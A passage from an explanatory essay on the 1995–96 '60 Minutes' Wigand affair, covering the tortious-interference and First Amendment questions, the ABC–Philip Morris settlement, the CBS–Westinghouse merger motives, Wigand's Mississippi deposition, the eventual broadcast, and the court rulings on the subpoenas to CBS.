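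McMenamin was kinder to the lawyers. He had himself advised newspapers and broadcasters before publication, and wrote that a recommendation not to air something was "no big deal", since clients don't always take the advice. No court had weighed a company's rights under a confidentiality agreement against the press's rights in this way, so he found the advice cautious but ordinary, and blamed Wallace for turning it into a public crisis. This is a fair defence of a warning about the broadcast, but it does much less to justify the order to have no further contact with Wigand, because by then the recorded interview had already given Brown and Williamson most of what it needed to allege a breach.

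### The First Amendment

Even if a court had found CBS's conduct improper, CBS could still have argued that the Constitution barred the claim. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has treated an award of damages under state law as a government restriction on speech, even when a private party brings the suit. *Sullivan* also required public officials suing for libel to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. The Court later extended this requirement to public figures, and Brown and Williamson would probably have counted as one, at least in the debate about tobacco.

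CBS's best precedent was *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a public figure could not recover for distress caused by a publication without proving a false statement of fact made with actual malice. CBS could have argued by analogy that Brown and Williamson should not be able to avoid that requirement by suing for interference instead of libel.

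Brown and Williamson would have relied on *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Dan Cohen, who worked on a campaign for governor of Minnesota, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to name him as their source. Two newspapers named him anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise. It reasoned that laws that apply to everyone also apply to the press, even if enforcing them incidentally affects reporting. Brown and Williamson could have argued that this reasoning covered tortious interference law, which also applies to everyone.

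The newspapers in *Cohen* had cited earlier rulings that protect the publication of truthful information lawfully obtained. CBS could have cited the same rulings, but Chasteen saw that this defense was weak because Brown and Williamson's whole complaint would have been that CBS had obtained the information unlawfully.

Chasteen nevertheless thought the Wigand case was closer to *Hustler*, for several reasons. Cohen wanted compensation for a lost job, while Brown and Williamson's losses would mostly have been damage to its reputation. Unlike the newspapers, which had made a promise to Cohen, CBS had promised Brown and Williamson nothing. The newspapers in *Cohen* were liable for publishing a name they already knew, whereas an interference claim could stop reporters from learning the facts at all.

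His best point is the one about the promise, because it's much easier to hold a newspaper to its own promise than to hold a broadcaster to an agreement between two other people. The point about newsgathering is weaker, because the general laws the Court listed in *Cohen* included trespass and the duty to answer grand jury subpoenas, both of which can keep reporters from getting information. The point about reputation does more to limit what Brown and Williamson could have collected than to show that it had no claim.

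*Hustler* was also hard to apply in practice, because actual malice concerns false statements and an interference claim does not require a false statement. Chasteen therefore proposed a different standard, borrowed from cases about the right to petition the government. In *Sierra Club v. Butz* (1972), environmental campaigners had asked federal officials to protect an area of northern California from logging, and a lumber company accused them of interfering with its business. The judge held that the company could win only if the petitioning was a "sham", meaning that its real purpose was to injure the company rather than to obtain government action.

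Under Chasteen's version, a journalist who persuades a source to break a nondisclosure agreement would not be liable if the purpose was to gather information about a public figure on a matter of public concern. A defendant who only wanted to harm the company or compete with it would get no protection. Philip Morris would have lost if it had persuaded Wigand to reveal Brown and Williamson's recipes. CBS would have won even if it disliked Brown and Williamson and made money from the programme.

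The proposal would have settled the Wigand case, but it was not the law in 1995. It also depends so heavily on the broadcaster's purpose that it doesn't address payment. A broadcaster that sincerely wanted to inform the public could apparently promise to cover all of a source's contract damages without being liable. Kovner, who was generally sympathetic to the press, was not prepared to go that far.

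Trial judges in New York were reaching a similar result more directly. The singer and actress Melba Moore attacked her former husband, Charles Huggins, on several television programmes after signing a divorce settlement that barred her from discussing him. Huggins sued the broadcasters for libel and interference. In August 1995, before Kaden made her decision, a judge dismissed his case against *The Jane Whitney Show*, holding that the First Amendment protected the programme when it asked Moore to discuss allegedly confidential matters. The Libel Defense Resource Center's *LibelLetter* (1996) reported that two other judges dismissed his suits against NBC and the talk-show host Maury Povich in early 1996. Povich's producers had broadcast their interview with Moore knowing about the agreement.

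These rulings helped CBS's argument, but a Kentucky court could have ignored them. The facts in those cases were also easier to defend than CBS's. The judge in the Povich case found that Moore had needed no inducement because she had started a media campaign with the help of a press agent, and CBS could not have argued the same about Wigand.

### How much could the company have collected?

Technically, the interview itself completed the breach, so Brown and Williamson might have had a claim even without a broadcast. But Goodale thought the damages for a private conversation would be trivial. The "real money", he wrote, would be in a suit over broadcasting the information to millions of viewers. By withholding the interview, CBS therefore reduced the damages the company could seek.

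Under section 774A of the Restatement, a successful plaintiff can recover the lost benefit of the contract, other financial losses that the interference caused, and damages for foreseeable harm to its reputation. Recovery is not limited, as it usually is in contract law, to losses the parties had in mind when they signed. Punitive damages may also be available. Foley and Schulz (1997), in *Damage Considerations When the Press Is Sued for Gathering the News*, still found few reported cases that explicitly addressed how much a plaintiff could claim for wrongs of this kind.

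*Texaco v. Pennzoil* was the obvious example of what could go wrong. In 1985 a Texas jury found that Texaco had interfered with Pennzoil's agreement to buy shares in Getty Oil, and awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court later cut the punitive damages to $1 billion, leaving a total of $8.53 billion. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987, after failing to avoid the enormous bond required while it appealed. CBS's lawyers were also worried about a bond, and the $10 billion to $15 billion they feared was on the same scale as the original verdict. At the time, Westinghouse was buying all of CBS for $5.4 billion.

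The comparison is frightening but not very close. Pennzoil had lost a share of an oil company, which a jury could price. Wigand's agreement earned Brown and Williamson nothing, since its purpose was to prevent harm. Chasteen argued that unless a competitor used the information, almost any loss from the broadcast, such as lower sales or a falling share price, would come from damage to the company's reputation. Under *Hustler* the company should not have been able to collect for that without proving actual malice. A federal judge had applied the same reasoning in 1995 in Food Lion's suit against ABC over a hidden-camera report. He ruled that the supermarket chain could not recover for injury to its reputation without meeting the requirements of a libel claim. If a Kentucky court had agreed, Brown and Williamson could have recovered only nominal damages in most circumstances.

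CBS had reason to take Brown and Williamson seriously, because the company had sued over one of its broadcasts before. In November 1981 Walter Jacobson, a commentator at CBS's Chicago station, told viewers that Viceroy had a strategy of attracting young people to smoking by associating cigarettes with "pot", wine, beer and sex. He relied on a Federal Trade Commission staff report that quoted a market-research proposal. Brown and Williamson said it had rejected the proposal, dismissed the advertising agency that forwarded it, and told a reporter from the station this before the broadcast. Its suit alleged libel and interference with its business.

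The trial court dismissed both claims, but a federal appeals court revived the libel suit in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. A jury trial followed, according to the decision in the later appeal, *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation v. Walter Jacobson and CBS, Inc* (Bauer, 1987). The company won, and in April 1988 the Supreme Court let the $3 million award stand. It was one of the largest libel verdicts an American court had upheld on appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Justices Uphold Libel Award to Cigarette Firm*. The case showed that Brown and Williamson was willing to fight CBS in court for years and could win. But the company won by showing that CBS had broadcast a damaging falsehood, and in 1995 CBS was confident that it could defeat a libel suit.

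Posner's discussion of the interference claim is more relevant, and both sides could have quoted it. In *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation v. Walter Jacobson and CBS, Inc*, Posner (1983) wrote that a person who persuades another to break a contract with a third commits the tort. He called this the "archetypal" case, and it describes what Bergman did with Wigand fairly well. Posner nevertheless upheld the dismissal, because the company was really complaining about its reputation. Almost any libel of a business might drive away some customers, and he doubted that Illinois courts would allow such an "end run" around the limits on libel suits. He added that Brown and Williamson had accused CBS in its complaint of trying to attract viewers, which was different from trying to disrupt the company's contracts.

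The ruling therefore did not defeat a claim based on Wigand's agreement, which involved a specific contract and a specific breach. It would have helped CBS more on damages. If Brown and Williamson had sought billions for the interview's harm to its reputation, CBS could have called that the same end run.

### How strong was the claim?

On the facts of October 1995, CBS would probably have won in the end. Brown and Williamson could prove that Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, that CBS knew about it, and that CBS had done a good deal to persuade him to talk. But it would have struggled to show that asking a former executive about a danger to public health was improper. To win anything like $10 billion, it would also have had to convince a court to award damages for the harm that true statements did to its reputation, and the Supreme Court's libel decisions gave CBS strong grounds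 to oppose such an award.

CBS could not be sure of winning quickly, though. The seven factors depend so much on the facts that a judge might well have left them to a Kentucky jury, and a large verdict could have forced CBS to post a ruinous bond before a higher court considered the First Amendment. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *MSG revives legal theory that once haunted '60 Minutes'* reports that judges in several states have since dismissed similar claims, but Kaden did not have those rulings. She had good reason to warn CBS about a suit and to refuse to insure Wigand against one, but much less legal reason to stop Bergman from checking the story.

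## Did legal risk or corporate interest decide the matter?

Kaden gave a legal reason for withholding the interview, but Brown and Williamson had not threatened to sue, and the industrial company Westinghouse was about to buy CBS, so many journalists suspected that CBS was really protecting the sale. A New York Times editorial quoted by Frontline suggested that the corporate officers "may have their minds on money rather than public service". Others suspected that executives wanted their own payments from the sale, or that Laurence Tisch, the chairman of CBS, wanted to shield his family's tobacco company. These explanations can overlap with the legal one, since a company about to be sold has more reason than usual to fear a lawsuit.

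### What happened at ABC

Six weeks before Kaden's final decision, ABC, which was also about to be sold, had settled a suit with the tobacco company Philip Morris. The dispute began with two reports on ABC's news magazine *Day One*, on 28 February and 7 March 1994. The producer, Walt Bogdanich, got the idea for the first, *Smoke Screen* (1994), from Clifford Douglas, a lawyer who campaigned against the industry.

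Its subject was "reconstituted" tobacco, which cigarette makers produce cheaply from stalks and stems. *Up in Smoke* (Shepard, 1995) describes how manufacturers mix the scraps with warm water, press out everything that dissolves, including the nicotine, and then put the extract back.

This part of ABC's story held up. The companies did not dispute it, but it was news to officials and smokers. The Food and Drug Administration regulated nicotine patches and gum but not cigarettes, because it assumed that the nicotine in cigarettes was just part of the plant. That assumption was harder to defend if manufacturers took nicotine out and chose to put it back.

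*Day One* left viewers with the impression that companies raised nicotine above tobacco's natural level. The correspondent, John Martin, asked a scientist at R.J. Reynolds why the company was "artificially spiking" its cigarettes, and the scientist denied that it was. The programme also showed trucks leaving the docks at Newark, New Jersey, where importers mixed nearly pure nicotine with alcohol for use on tobacco. Martin said the records of deliveries to Philip Morris came from the 1980s, but the pictures suggested that the practice continued. Philip Morris said that its reconstituted tobacco had only about 75% of the nicotine in natural tobacco, and that it had used no outside extracts in its American brands since the end of 1993.

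Some of ABC's evidence was also weaker than the broadcast suggested. Bogdan Prokopczyk, who had tested tobacco for the programme, said on air that someone had probably added nicotine, but later testified that the levels were within the normal range. The programme's anonymous source, a former Reynolds manager nicknamed "Deep Cough", had said no when Bogdanich repeatedly asked whether companies were boosting nicotine, but ABC left those answers out.

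Philip Morris sued ABC for libel in Richmond, Virginia, on 24 March 1994. According to the Reporters Committee's *Philip Morris files $10 billion libel suit* (1994), the company demanded $5 billion in compensation and $5 billion in punitive damages. Reynolds also sued. ABC fought the case for seventeen months, then settled on 21 August 1995, shortly before the trial.

ABC published a narrow apology, which Philip Morris reprinted in full in an advertisement (Frontline, *apology accepted*). The network said it should not have reported that Philip Morris "adds significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources". It did not withdraw its claim that companies used reconstituted tobacco to control nicotine and keep people smoking. Shepard argues that ABC apologised for something it never said. ABC did not use those exact words, but she also thinks an average viewer would have taken the programme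 to mean something close to them, so ABC did have something to correct.

Few people noticed how limited the apology was. Philip Morris bought about 700 full-page advertisements headed "Apology accepted". Bogdanich and Martin had refused to sign the settlement's apology, and ABC forbade them to defend themselves. ABC also agreed to pay the other side's legal fees, which Frontline reports came to about $15 million, after early estimates of $2 million to $3 million.

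### Did the Disney deal make ABC settle?

The Walt Disney Company agreed to buy ABC's parent, Capital Cities/ABC, for $19 billion three weeks before the settlement. Shepard cites a New York Times report that ABC's outside lawyers put their chance of winning at 65%. *‘Frontline’ Asks*, a Los Angeles Times review of Frontline's film about the two networks, quotes a lawyer who had fought many tobacco cases calling the takeover the "overriding factor". Media Beat (1995), an opinion column critical of both networks, says ABC's general counsel had reportedly assured Disney during the negotiations that the suit could be settled. That would connect the sale to the settlement, but the column does not say who reported the assurance.

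ABC also had ordinary reasons to settle. Even with a 65% chance of winning, it faced a 35% risk of losing, and the jury would have come from a city where Philip Morris was a major employer. Kovner pointed out to Frontline that ABC could have won in Virginia and then faced Reynolds in North Carolina. Thomas Murphy, who ran Capital Cities/ABC and took part in the settlement talks, had been on Texaco's board when Pennzoil won its huge verdict against the company.

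Disney also agreed to buy ABC while the $10 billion suit was still pending, so a huge claim did not make a media company unsaleable. Disney may, however, have expected ABC to settle.

ABC also dropped a tobacco programme when it had no merger pending. The network had paid the documentary maker Martin Koughan $420,000 for an hour on how tobacco companies attracted smokers abroad. Koughan says that on the day Philip Morris sued, a producer called to say he would have to rework it. The programme never aired. An ABC executive said it was boring and had nothing new in it, while Koughan blamed intimidation by Philip Morris. If he was right, a lawsuit alone had made ABC more cautious sixteen months before the Disney deal.

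Brenner writes that Kaden told friends she was trying to keep CBS out of the nightmare ABC had been through. Kaden had heard that Philip Morris delivered a million pages of documents to ABC on red paper, which could not be photocopied, and that a Virginia judge had refused to call this abusive. But the two cases were very different, because ABC had broadcast its report, made a mistake and been sued, while CBS had not finished its story or been sued.

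### What people at CBS stood to gain

Laurence Tisch announced the $5.4 billion sale of CBS to Westinghouse on 1 August 1995, two days before Wallace interviewed Wigand. Tisch and his brother Robert controlled Loews Corporation, a conglomerate with hotel, insurance and cigarette businesses. Loews disclosed in its *Schedule 13D/A* (1995), an ownership filing of 3 August, that it held 17% of CBS and had promised Westinghouse it would vote for the merger.

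The deal closed on 24 November. Loews received $901.7 million in cash for its shares, according to its *Schedule 13D/A* (1995) of 27 November. The Los Angeles Times' *CEO Tisch Stands to Profit Handsomely From Sale of CBS to Westinghouse* had estimated the pretax profit at $597 million and put the two brothers' share of Loews at 32%.

On 18 October, CBS listed its executives' gains in a proxy statement, a document for shareholders about to vote. Frontline gives the figures as about $1.2 million for Kaden, $1.46 million for Ober, $2.2 million for Peter Lund, who ran the broadcasting group, and about $12 million for Tisch. Brenner puts Kaden's total at close to $5 million and Ober's at around $4 million. Her figure for Ober includes severance and stock options, so she probably counted more than the proxy statement listed. Shepard writes that Kaden, Ober and Lund were all involved in dropping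 the interview.

The Los Angeles Times' *Network of Woes* reported that Ober might leave the network under Westinghouse because CBS News was weak. That prospect may have given him less reason to think about the newsroom's long-term reputation and more to think about the payout, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced him.

Kaden's position is harder to judge. She was to receive about $1.2 million when the sale was completed, and would have lost it if a lawsuit had stopped the sale. But her client was the corporation, whose shareholders also wanted the sale, and even a general counsel with no payment coming would have had to consider the risk to it. Because her personal interest and her professional duty supported the same advice, it is almost impossible to tell from the advice which one motivated her. The usual remedy is disclosure. Kovner didn't think Kaden had to withdraw, but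 said that telling *60 Minutes* about her stake might have been a good idea. The proxy statement appeared sixteen days after her final decision.

### The Tisch family's tobacco company

Loews also owned Lorillard, the maker of Kent and Newport. Laurence Tisch's son Andrew headed Lorillard. He had testified beside Sandefur in April 1994 and was one of the seven executives in the Justice Department's perjury inquiry. According to Frontline, *60 Minutes* learned in July 1995 that Wigand would be a witness. At the meeting on 12 September, Bergman said the inquiry was reportedly concentrating on Andrew Tisch and the chairman of R.J. Reynolds. Brenner reports that someone there asked how they could broadcast a piece "that might put the chairman's son in jail".

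The interview itself was probably less dangerous to Andrew Tisch than that remark suggests. Wigand had never worked for Lorillard, and his evidence about perjury concerned what Sandefur had said in private. CBS also could not stop Wigand from talking to prosecutors by withholding the interview. A broadcast could still have embarrassed the family and put more public pressure on the Justice Department.

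The other connection was a deal, never completed, for Loews to buy six cigarette brands from Brown and Williamson. In early 1996 Shepard wrote that Loews had bought them, and the supposed purchase has become part of the case against CBS.

Brown and Williamson had to sell the brands. Its parent had bought the American Tobacco Company, and in April 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered it to give up some of the assets. The FTC then asked for public comments on an application to sell Montclair, Malibu and four other discount brands to Lorillard (FTC, 1995). On 10 April 1996 (FTC, 1996), the commissioners rejected the application by four votes to one, saying they doubted that Lorillard would compete hard on price. Brown and Williamson's parent found another buyer, Commonwealth, and the commission approved that sale in October 1996 (FTC, 1997).

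Lorillard was pursuing the brands in the autumn of 1995, when nobody knew that the FTC would object, so the deal's failure does not settle the question of motive. The timing also looks odd. Brenner reports that Liggett, a smaller cigarette company, believed in mid-October that it was the highest bidder. Then Brown and Williamson's lawyers stopped answering its calls, and Liggett learned that Lorillard had won. A lawyer for Brown and Williamson said Lorillard's offer was financially better.

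The other evidence fits poorly with the theory that Brown and Williamson was returning a favour. CBS had tried to keep its contact with Wigand secret from the company, which could hardly have rewarded the network for dropping an interview it didn't know about. The deal was also small. Bergman put the value of the brands at $35 million, less than 4% of what Loews received for its CBS shares. The Tisches may not have wanted CBS to fight a company they were doing business with, but there is no direct evidence of this.

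Laurence Tisch denied any part in the decision to withhold the interview. He told Brenner that he learned of it from the newspapers, had nothing to do with Lorillard, and knew nothing about its brands. He had been on the board of Getty Oil during the takeover battle that led to Texaco's bankruptcy, and had testified in the case, but he denied that this experience had influenced CBS.

Wallace found it hard to believe that Tisch hadn't known about the interview. He asked Kaden whether she had told Tisch, and when she said no, he asked why a general counsel would keep such a thing from her chairman. Kovner, speaking from outside the company, said Tisch had apparently chosen to stay out of anything at CBS connected with tobacco, because of Lorillard. That would explain Kaden's silence, but she could still have guessed what Tisch wanted.

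### How a weak claim can deter a company about to be sold

The sale could have affected the decision even if nobody at CBS acted dishonestly, because avoiding a small chance of an enormous loss can be worth a lot of money.

Suppose CBS had a 1% chance of losing the $15 billion that Hewitt mentioned at the National Press Club. The expected loss, the probability multiplied by the amount, would be $150 million, or about 2.8% of the $5.4 billion sale price.

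No single news segment could earn CBS anything like $150 million. A company that isn't for sale might still take the risk, because it would have years to fight the claim and its owners would benefit if it won. But CBS had less than three months between Kaden's first intervention and the closing of the sale. Westinghouse could not have judged the claim's strength in that time, but it might have asked for a lower price or a delay. The sellers would then have lost money even if a court later dismissed the suit.

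The 1% in this calculation is invented, and the $15 billion is what the lawyers feared the tobacco company might claim, far more than it was likely to collect. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a $15 billion judgment had wiped out CBS, its owners would have lost about $5.4 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $54 million, or 1% of the price.

Other omissions make the risk look too small. CBS would have had to pay lawyers whatever the result. Wallace remembered an appeal bond of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which was 19% to 28% of the sale price. CBS would have needed the bond after losing at trial even if it went on to win the appeal, so it was more likely to need a bond than to lose the case in the end.

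The calculation also leaves out the value of the story. Withholding it damaged the reputation of CBS's most profitable news programme and kept information about a deadly product from the public. If a news organisation considers only the cost of being sued, it will nearly always find a reason not to broadcast.

### What is on record and what people have inferred

Official filings establish the payments, Loews's stake in CBS and Lorillard's attempt to buy the brands. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that any of these influenced Kaden's advice. Bergman, who had strong reason to make the accusation, conceded in 1999 that there was "no hard evidence" that the merger money had led anyone to use tortious interference to stop the story. He relied on the circumstances and argued that *60 Minutes* should have told viewers about them. The program did tell viewers in November that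 Tisch owned Lorillard, as the Los Angeles Times noted, but it did not tell them what the executives would receive.

CBS spokesman Tom Goodman told Shepard that the decisions "were made independently of the merger". Martin Franks, a senior vice-president, told Frontline that CBS was not necessarily obliged to make everyone understand its decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the same film, Wallace said the idea that there was no connection "beggars belief". In 1997 he said he was sure Westinghouse's reluctance to buy into a huge lawsuit was one of the reasons, but he cited no request from Westinghouse.

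Kovner did not think the sale had affected Kaden's judgement. He said she had a duty to give CBS her best advice and had consulted an excellent outside lawyer in a field she did not know well. He also criticised her order to stop the reporting, so he was not simply defending her. He thought people suspected the merger only because CBS had failed to explain that Bergman's promise to Wigand was an obstacle to a broadcast. But the promise can't have been Kaden's main reason, because she told the journalists she feared a lawsuit.

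The order of events partly supports both theories. CBS's lawyers had known about Wigand since 1994 and had discussed a libel indemnity for him in June 1995, but Kaden did not intervene until September. In between, Tisch had announced the sale, Wigand had recorded the interview and ABC had given in to Philip Morris. Any of these could have prompted her to intervene, and they happened too close together for the dates to show which did.

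After the sale closed on 24 November, CBS did not change its mind for another ten weeks, by which time the Wall Street Journal had published Wigand's testimony from another case. The delay suggests that the sale was not the only obstacle and that the fear of a lawsuit was real. It is weaker evidence about what CBS's old management had wanted, since by then Westinghouse would have had to pay any damages.

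Most plausibly, Kaden genuinely feared a lawsuit, and the sale made CBS's management less willing to risk one. The evidence for her fear is what she told the journalists and ABC's recent experience. The sale's effect on management is an inference from its size and timing. The evidence that executives acted for their own payouts is weaker, and the evidence that Tisch was protecting Lorillard is weaker still.

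Later accounts often drop these distinctions. The television critic of the Los Angeles Times admitted within days that the theories about motive were "sheer speculation", though legitimate. Thirty years later, TheWrap's *‘60 Minutes’ vs. a Corporate Merger?* stated as fact that *60 Minutes* had given in to avoid obstructing the Westinghouse deal. The advice of DeVore, the outside lawyer, is probably the best unpublished evidence, because he was not among the executives due a payment from the sale. If he independently recommended stopping the reporting as well as the broadcast, the case against Kaden would be much weaker.

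## How did the interview finally reach the air, and what became of the case against Wigand?

Brown and Williamson sued Wigand in a Kentucky state court on 21 November 1995, four days after the Daily News named him. He was the only defendant. Simpson lists the claims as theft, fraud, breach of contract, breach of his duties of loyalty to the company, and violation of Kentucky's trade-secrets law. Besides objecting to the CBS interview, the company accused Wigand of giving confidential papers to the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, offering himself as an expert witness in two civil suits, and helping the attorney general of Mississippi in a case against the tobacco industry.

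The same day, a Kentucky judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred Wigand from disclosing confidential information and from testifying in any proceeding without first consulting Brown and Williamson. The order was directed at Wigand, and CBS already had its tape, so it was not a prior restraint on CBS, meaning a court order that stops publication in advance. Brenner writes that Wigand was leaving school in late November when a car came towards him across the parking lot. "I thought it was the end," he told her. The driver had come to serve him with papers from the company.

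National Public Radio reported on the day of the suit that CBS would pay any costs Wigand faced in it, according to a summary by Lehigh University. This matched the full indemnity Ober had promised four days earlier. CBS could pay his lawyers and any damages, but it could not go to jail for him if he disobeyed the order. It's unclear how much of the bill CBS paid. In FRONTLINE's *Richard Scruggs*, Scruggs, a Mississippi trial lawyer who represented Wigand, said his side had found and paid lawyers in Kentucky to defend him. Wigand had five sets of lawyers by January, so both accounts may be true.

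### Testifying in Mississippi

Mississippi had sued 13 tobacco companies in May 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. Scruggs was running and financing the case for his old classmate Mike Moore, the state's attorney general. Moore subpoenaed Wigand to give a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial. On 27 November, according to a PBS timeline, the Kentucky judge clarified that the restraining order covered testimony in any court case. The next day a Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in Mississippi and that the state's lawyers could question Wigand.

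That ruling let the deposition go ahead, but a judge in Kentucky, where Wigand lived, could still jail him for contempt of court, the offence of disobeying a court's order. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar conflict between two states in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998). It held that a Michigan injunction against a former General Motors engineer could not stop a Missouri court from hearing his testimony in somebody else's lawsuit.

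Compelled testimony offered a way around Wigand's contract because a private agreement generally cannot excuse a witness from giving evidence that a court requires. Otherwise a company could buy the silence of anyone who had seen it break the law. Wigand's agreements allowed him to testify if Brown and Williamson had notice and could send a lawyer, and both conditions could be met because the company was a defendant in the Mississippi case. Testimony would also be safer for journalists to use than an interview, since quoting a witness does not involve persuading him to break a contract.

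Wigand travelled to Pascagoula, Mississippi, to testify under a subpoena, but he had some choice about going, because a Mississippi subpoena does not ordinarily bind someone in Kentucky. In *Inside the Tobacco Deal*, a Frontline film by Bergman and Docherty, Scruggs recalled telling Wigand that it was not too late to back out. Brown and Williamson could therefore have argued that Wigand testified voluntarily and used the subpoena as cover. Its complaint already treated his cooperation with Moore as a breach.

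Wigand spent the night before the deposition at Scruggs's house, which armed guards swept for listening devices. On 29 November, before the deposition, he met Justice Department lawyers for several hours about their inquiry into fire-safe cigarettes. He then took so long to decide whether to testify that the tobacco lawyers in the courthouse were betting he would not come. There were about 15 of them by Brenner's account and 30 in the film. The tobacco lawyers interrupted so often that Ron Motley, who was questioning Wigand for the state, threatened to walk up to him and take his answers whether or not they could hear.

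Under oath, Wigand repeated his charges about Sandefur and the edited minutes. He also said that Brown and Williamson had genetically engineered tobacco plants and illegally shipped the seeds to Brazil. This accusation gained some support in January 1998, when the Justice Department charged a biotechnology company, DNA Plant Technology, over its part in developing a high-nicotine tobacco and illegally exporting the seeds to Brazil.

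Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the restraining order on the day Wigand testified, and Brown and Williamson asked the Kentucky court to hold him in contempt. The state's Supreme Court temporarily suspended the order in December but ultimately refused to lift it. Wigand moved the case to federal court on 21 December, arguing that subpoenas from two federal grand juries meant he was acting under federal officers. Judge Simpson rejected the argument on 24 January 1996. He held that testifying does not turn a private citizen into a federal agent, and that the company had sued over other conduct before Wigand received those subpoenas. The case went back to the Kentucky court two days before the scheduled contempt hearing.

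Meanwhile the Mississippi judge, William Myers, had sealed the deposition. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995), several news organisations, including CBS, asked him to unseal it. CBS was therefore seeking the release of testimony very similar to the interview it was refusing to broadcast.

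### The Wall Street Journal goes first

The Wall Street Journal obtained the sealed deposition and published extracts on its front page on 26 January, with the full text on its website. Nobody has established who gave it to the paper. According to PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition From New York PR*, Moore later alleged that John Scanlon, a publicist for Brown and Williamson, had leaked information from it to the Journal and *60 Minutes*. Scanlon had no obvious reason to spread Wigand's accusations against his own client. But Moore also alleged that material from the deposition had reached a dossier attacking Wigand, and discrediting him would be a more plausible motive.

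CBS responded that night by leading its *Evening News* with Wigand and showing part of the August interview, so he first appeared on the network nine days before the *60 Minutes* broadcast. Wallace announced the same day that the full story would run on 4 February.

*CBS Finally to Air Tobacco Interview* (Carter, 1996) quotes Peter Lund, by then president of CBS, as saying that the deposition was "a matter of public record". However, the deposition was under seal, and the Journal had published a leaked copy. Its publication also did little to answer the claim Kaden had feared, since any breach Bergman had caused was complete once Wallace recorded the interview.

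But the publication greatly reduced the damages Brown and Williamson could hope to collect from CBS, because the company could hardly blame the network for all the harm done by accusations that anyone could already read online. CBS also had less to lose by provoking the company, which now knew about the interview and was already suing Wigand over it.

Hewitt gave some of the credit to Westinghouse, the network's new owner. "Before Westinghouse, it was devoid of hope," he told Carter. The timing points more strongly to the Journal, since the interview had remained unaired for nine weeks after Westinghouse took over.

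Bergman's promise not to air the interview without Wigand's permission had also become less of an obstacle. In Focus 580's *The Tobacco Industry and the Safety of Tobacco Use*, a radio interview recorded about five years after the affair, Wigand said he was supposed to control the tape until he had a lawyer and his family had physical protection. By January he had several lawyers, and he said CBS had provided the protection.

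### The broadcast of 4 February

Wallace opened by reminding viewers that management had feared a lawsuit and telling them that the Journal had now published testimony repeating many of Wigand's charges. He added that a lawsuit was still possible, but "not putting Jeffrey Wigand's story on '60 Minutes' no longer is." His reason for airing the interview was editorial, that CBS could no longer justify silence about a story the public already had.

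The first half used the August interview. Besides making the charges about nicotine, coumarin and the suppressed research, Wigand said Brown and Williamson added glycerol to keep its tobacco moist, and that the glycerol turned into acrolein when it burned. Wallace quoted the American Council on Science and Health, which said acrolein was extremely irritating to the lungs and that recent research showed it acting like a carcinogen, though nobody had yet classified it as one.

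For the second half, Wallace interviewed Wigand again about the company's attempt to discredit him. Brown and Williamson had hired investigators to look into his life, and its lawyers had compiled the results into a 500-page dossier alleging, among other things, that he had pleaded guilty to wife-beating and shoplifting. Wallace answered with the Journal's investigation, published on 1 February, which found "scanty or contradictory evidence" for many of the serious allegations and called the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting demonstrably untrue. Wallace also told viewers that Lucretia Wigand had filed for divorce, citing spousal abuse.

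Gordon Smith, the company's lawyer, replied on camera that the Journal was "dead wrong" and had ignored scores of lies the company had shown it. He insisted the dossier contained no material inaccuracies. Smith also said CBS had an interest in making Wigand believable because it had paid him. Wallace then explained the consulting fee, which *60 Minutes* had left out in November.

The broadcast gave Brown and Williamson a real chance to attack Wigand's character but gave less attention to its side of the scientific dispute. Wallace gave one sentence to the denials by lawyers for Sandefur and the company. He had told viewers in his introduction that the company was "trying to destroy the reputation" of a man who refused to keep quiet. The attorneys general of Mississippi, Florida and Minnesota vouched for Wigand, but all three were suing the industry and needed juries to believe him. The tobacco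 companies' lawyers had not yet cross-examined him.

### The subpoenas to CBS

Brown and Williamson never sued CBS, but for its case against Wigand it subpoenaed the network's unused footage and other unpublished material and demanded depositions from eight employees, including Wallace and Safer. CBS told New York judge Robert Lippmann that the tobacco company did not need any of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Rebuts Tobacco Firm Claim*.

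New York's shield law protects journalists' unpublished material even when the source is not confidential. To overcome that protection, Brown and Williamson had to show that the material was highly relevant, was critical or necessary to the case, and was not available from any other source. Lippmann quashed the subpoenas in late February. *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1996) reported that he found the company had not shown the material to be critical and could ask Wigand for anything CBS had not broadcast. He also warned that unrestrained demands of this kind would consume a great deal of news organisations' time and money and make confidential sources harder to obtain.

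Four judges of the New York Appellate Division upheld his decision on 6 June 1996, in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand*. They agreed with the company that the interview material was highly relevant, since the suit accused Wigand of giving information to *60 Minutes*. But the company already had "ample proof" of the breach in the tapes of the broadcast. The company argued that it also needed CBS's files to measure its losses, but the judges found this argument too vague. The company had also objected to treating Wigand as an alternative source, calling him "totally lacking in credibility", but the judges did not have to decide whether he counted as one.

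The broadcast therefore helped CBS resist the subpoenas but gave Brown and Williamson evidence against Wigand. If CBS had kept the interview off the air, Brown and Williamson could have argued more strongly that it needed the tape. The rulings also kept the company from questioning CBS's staff about how Bergman had won Wigand over. Their testimony would have been valuable evidence in any later suit against the network.

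### How the suit against Wigand ended

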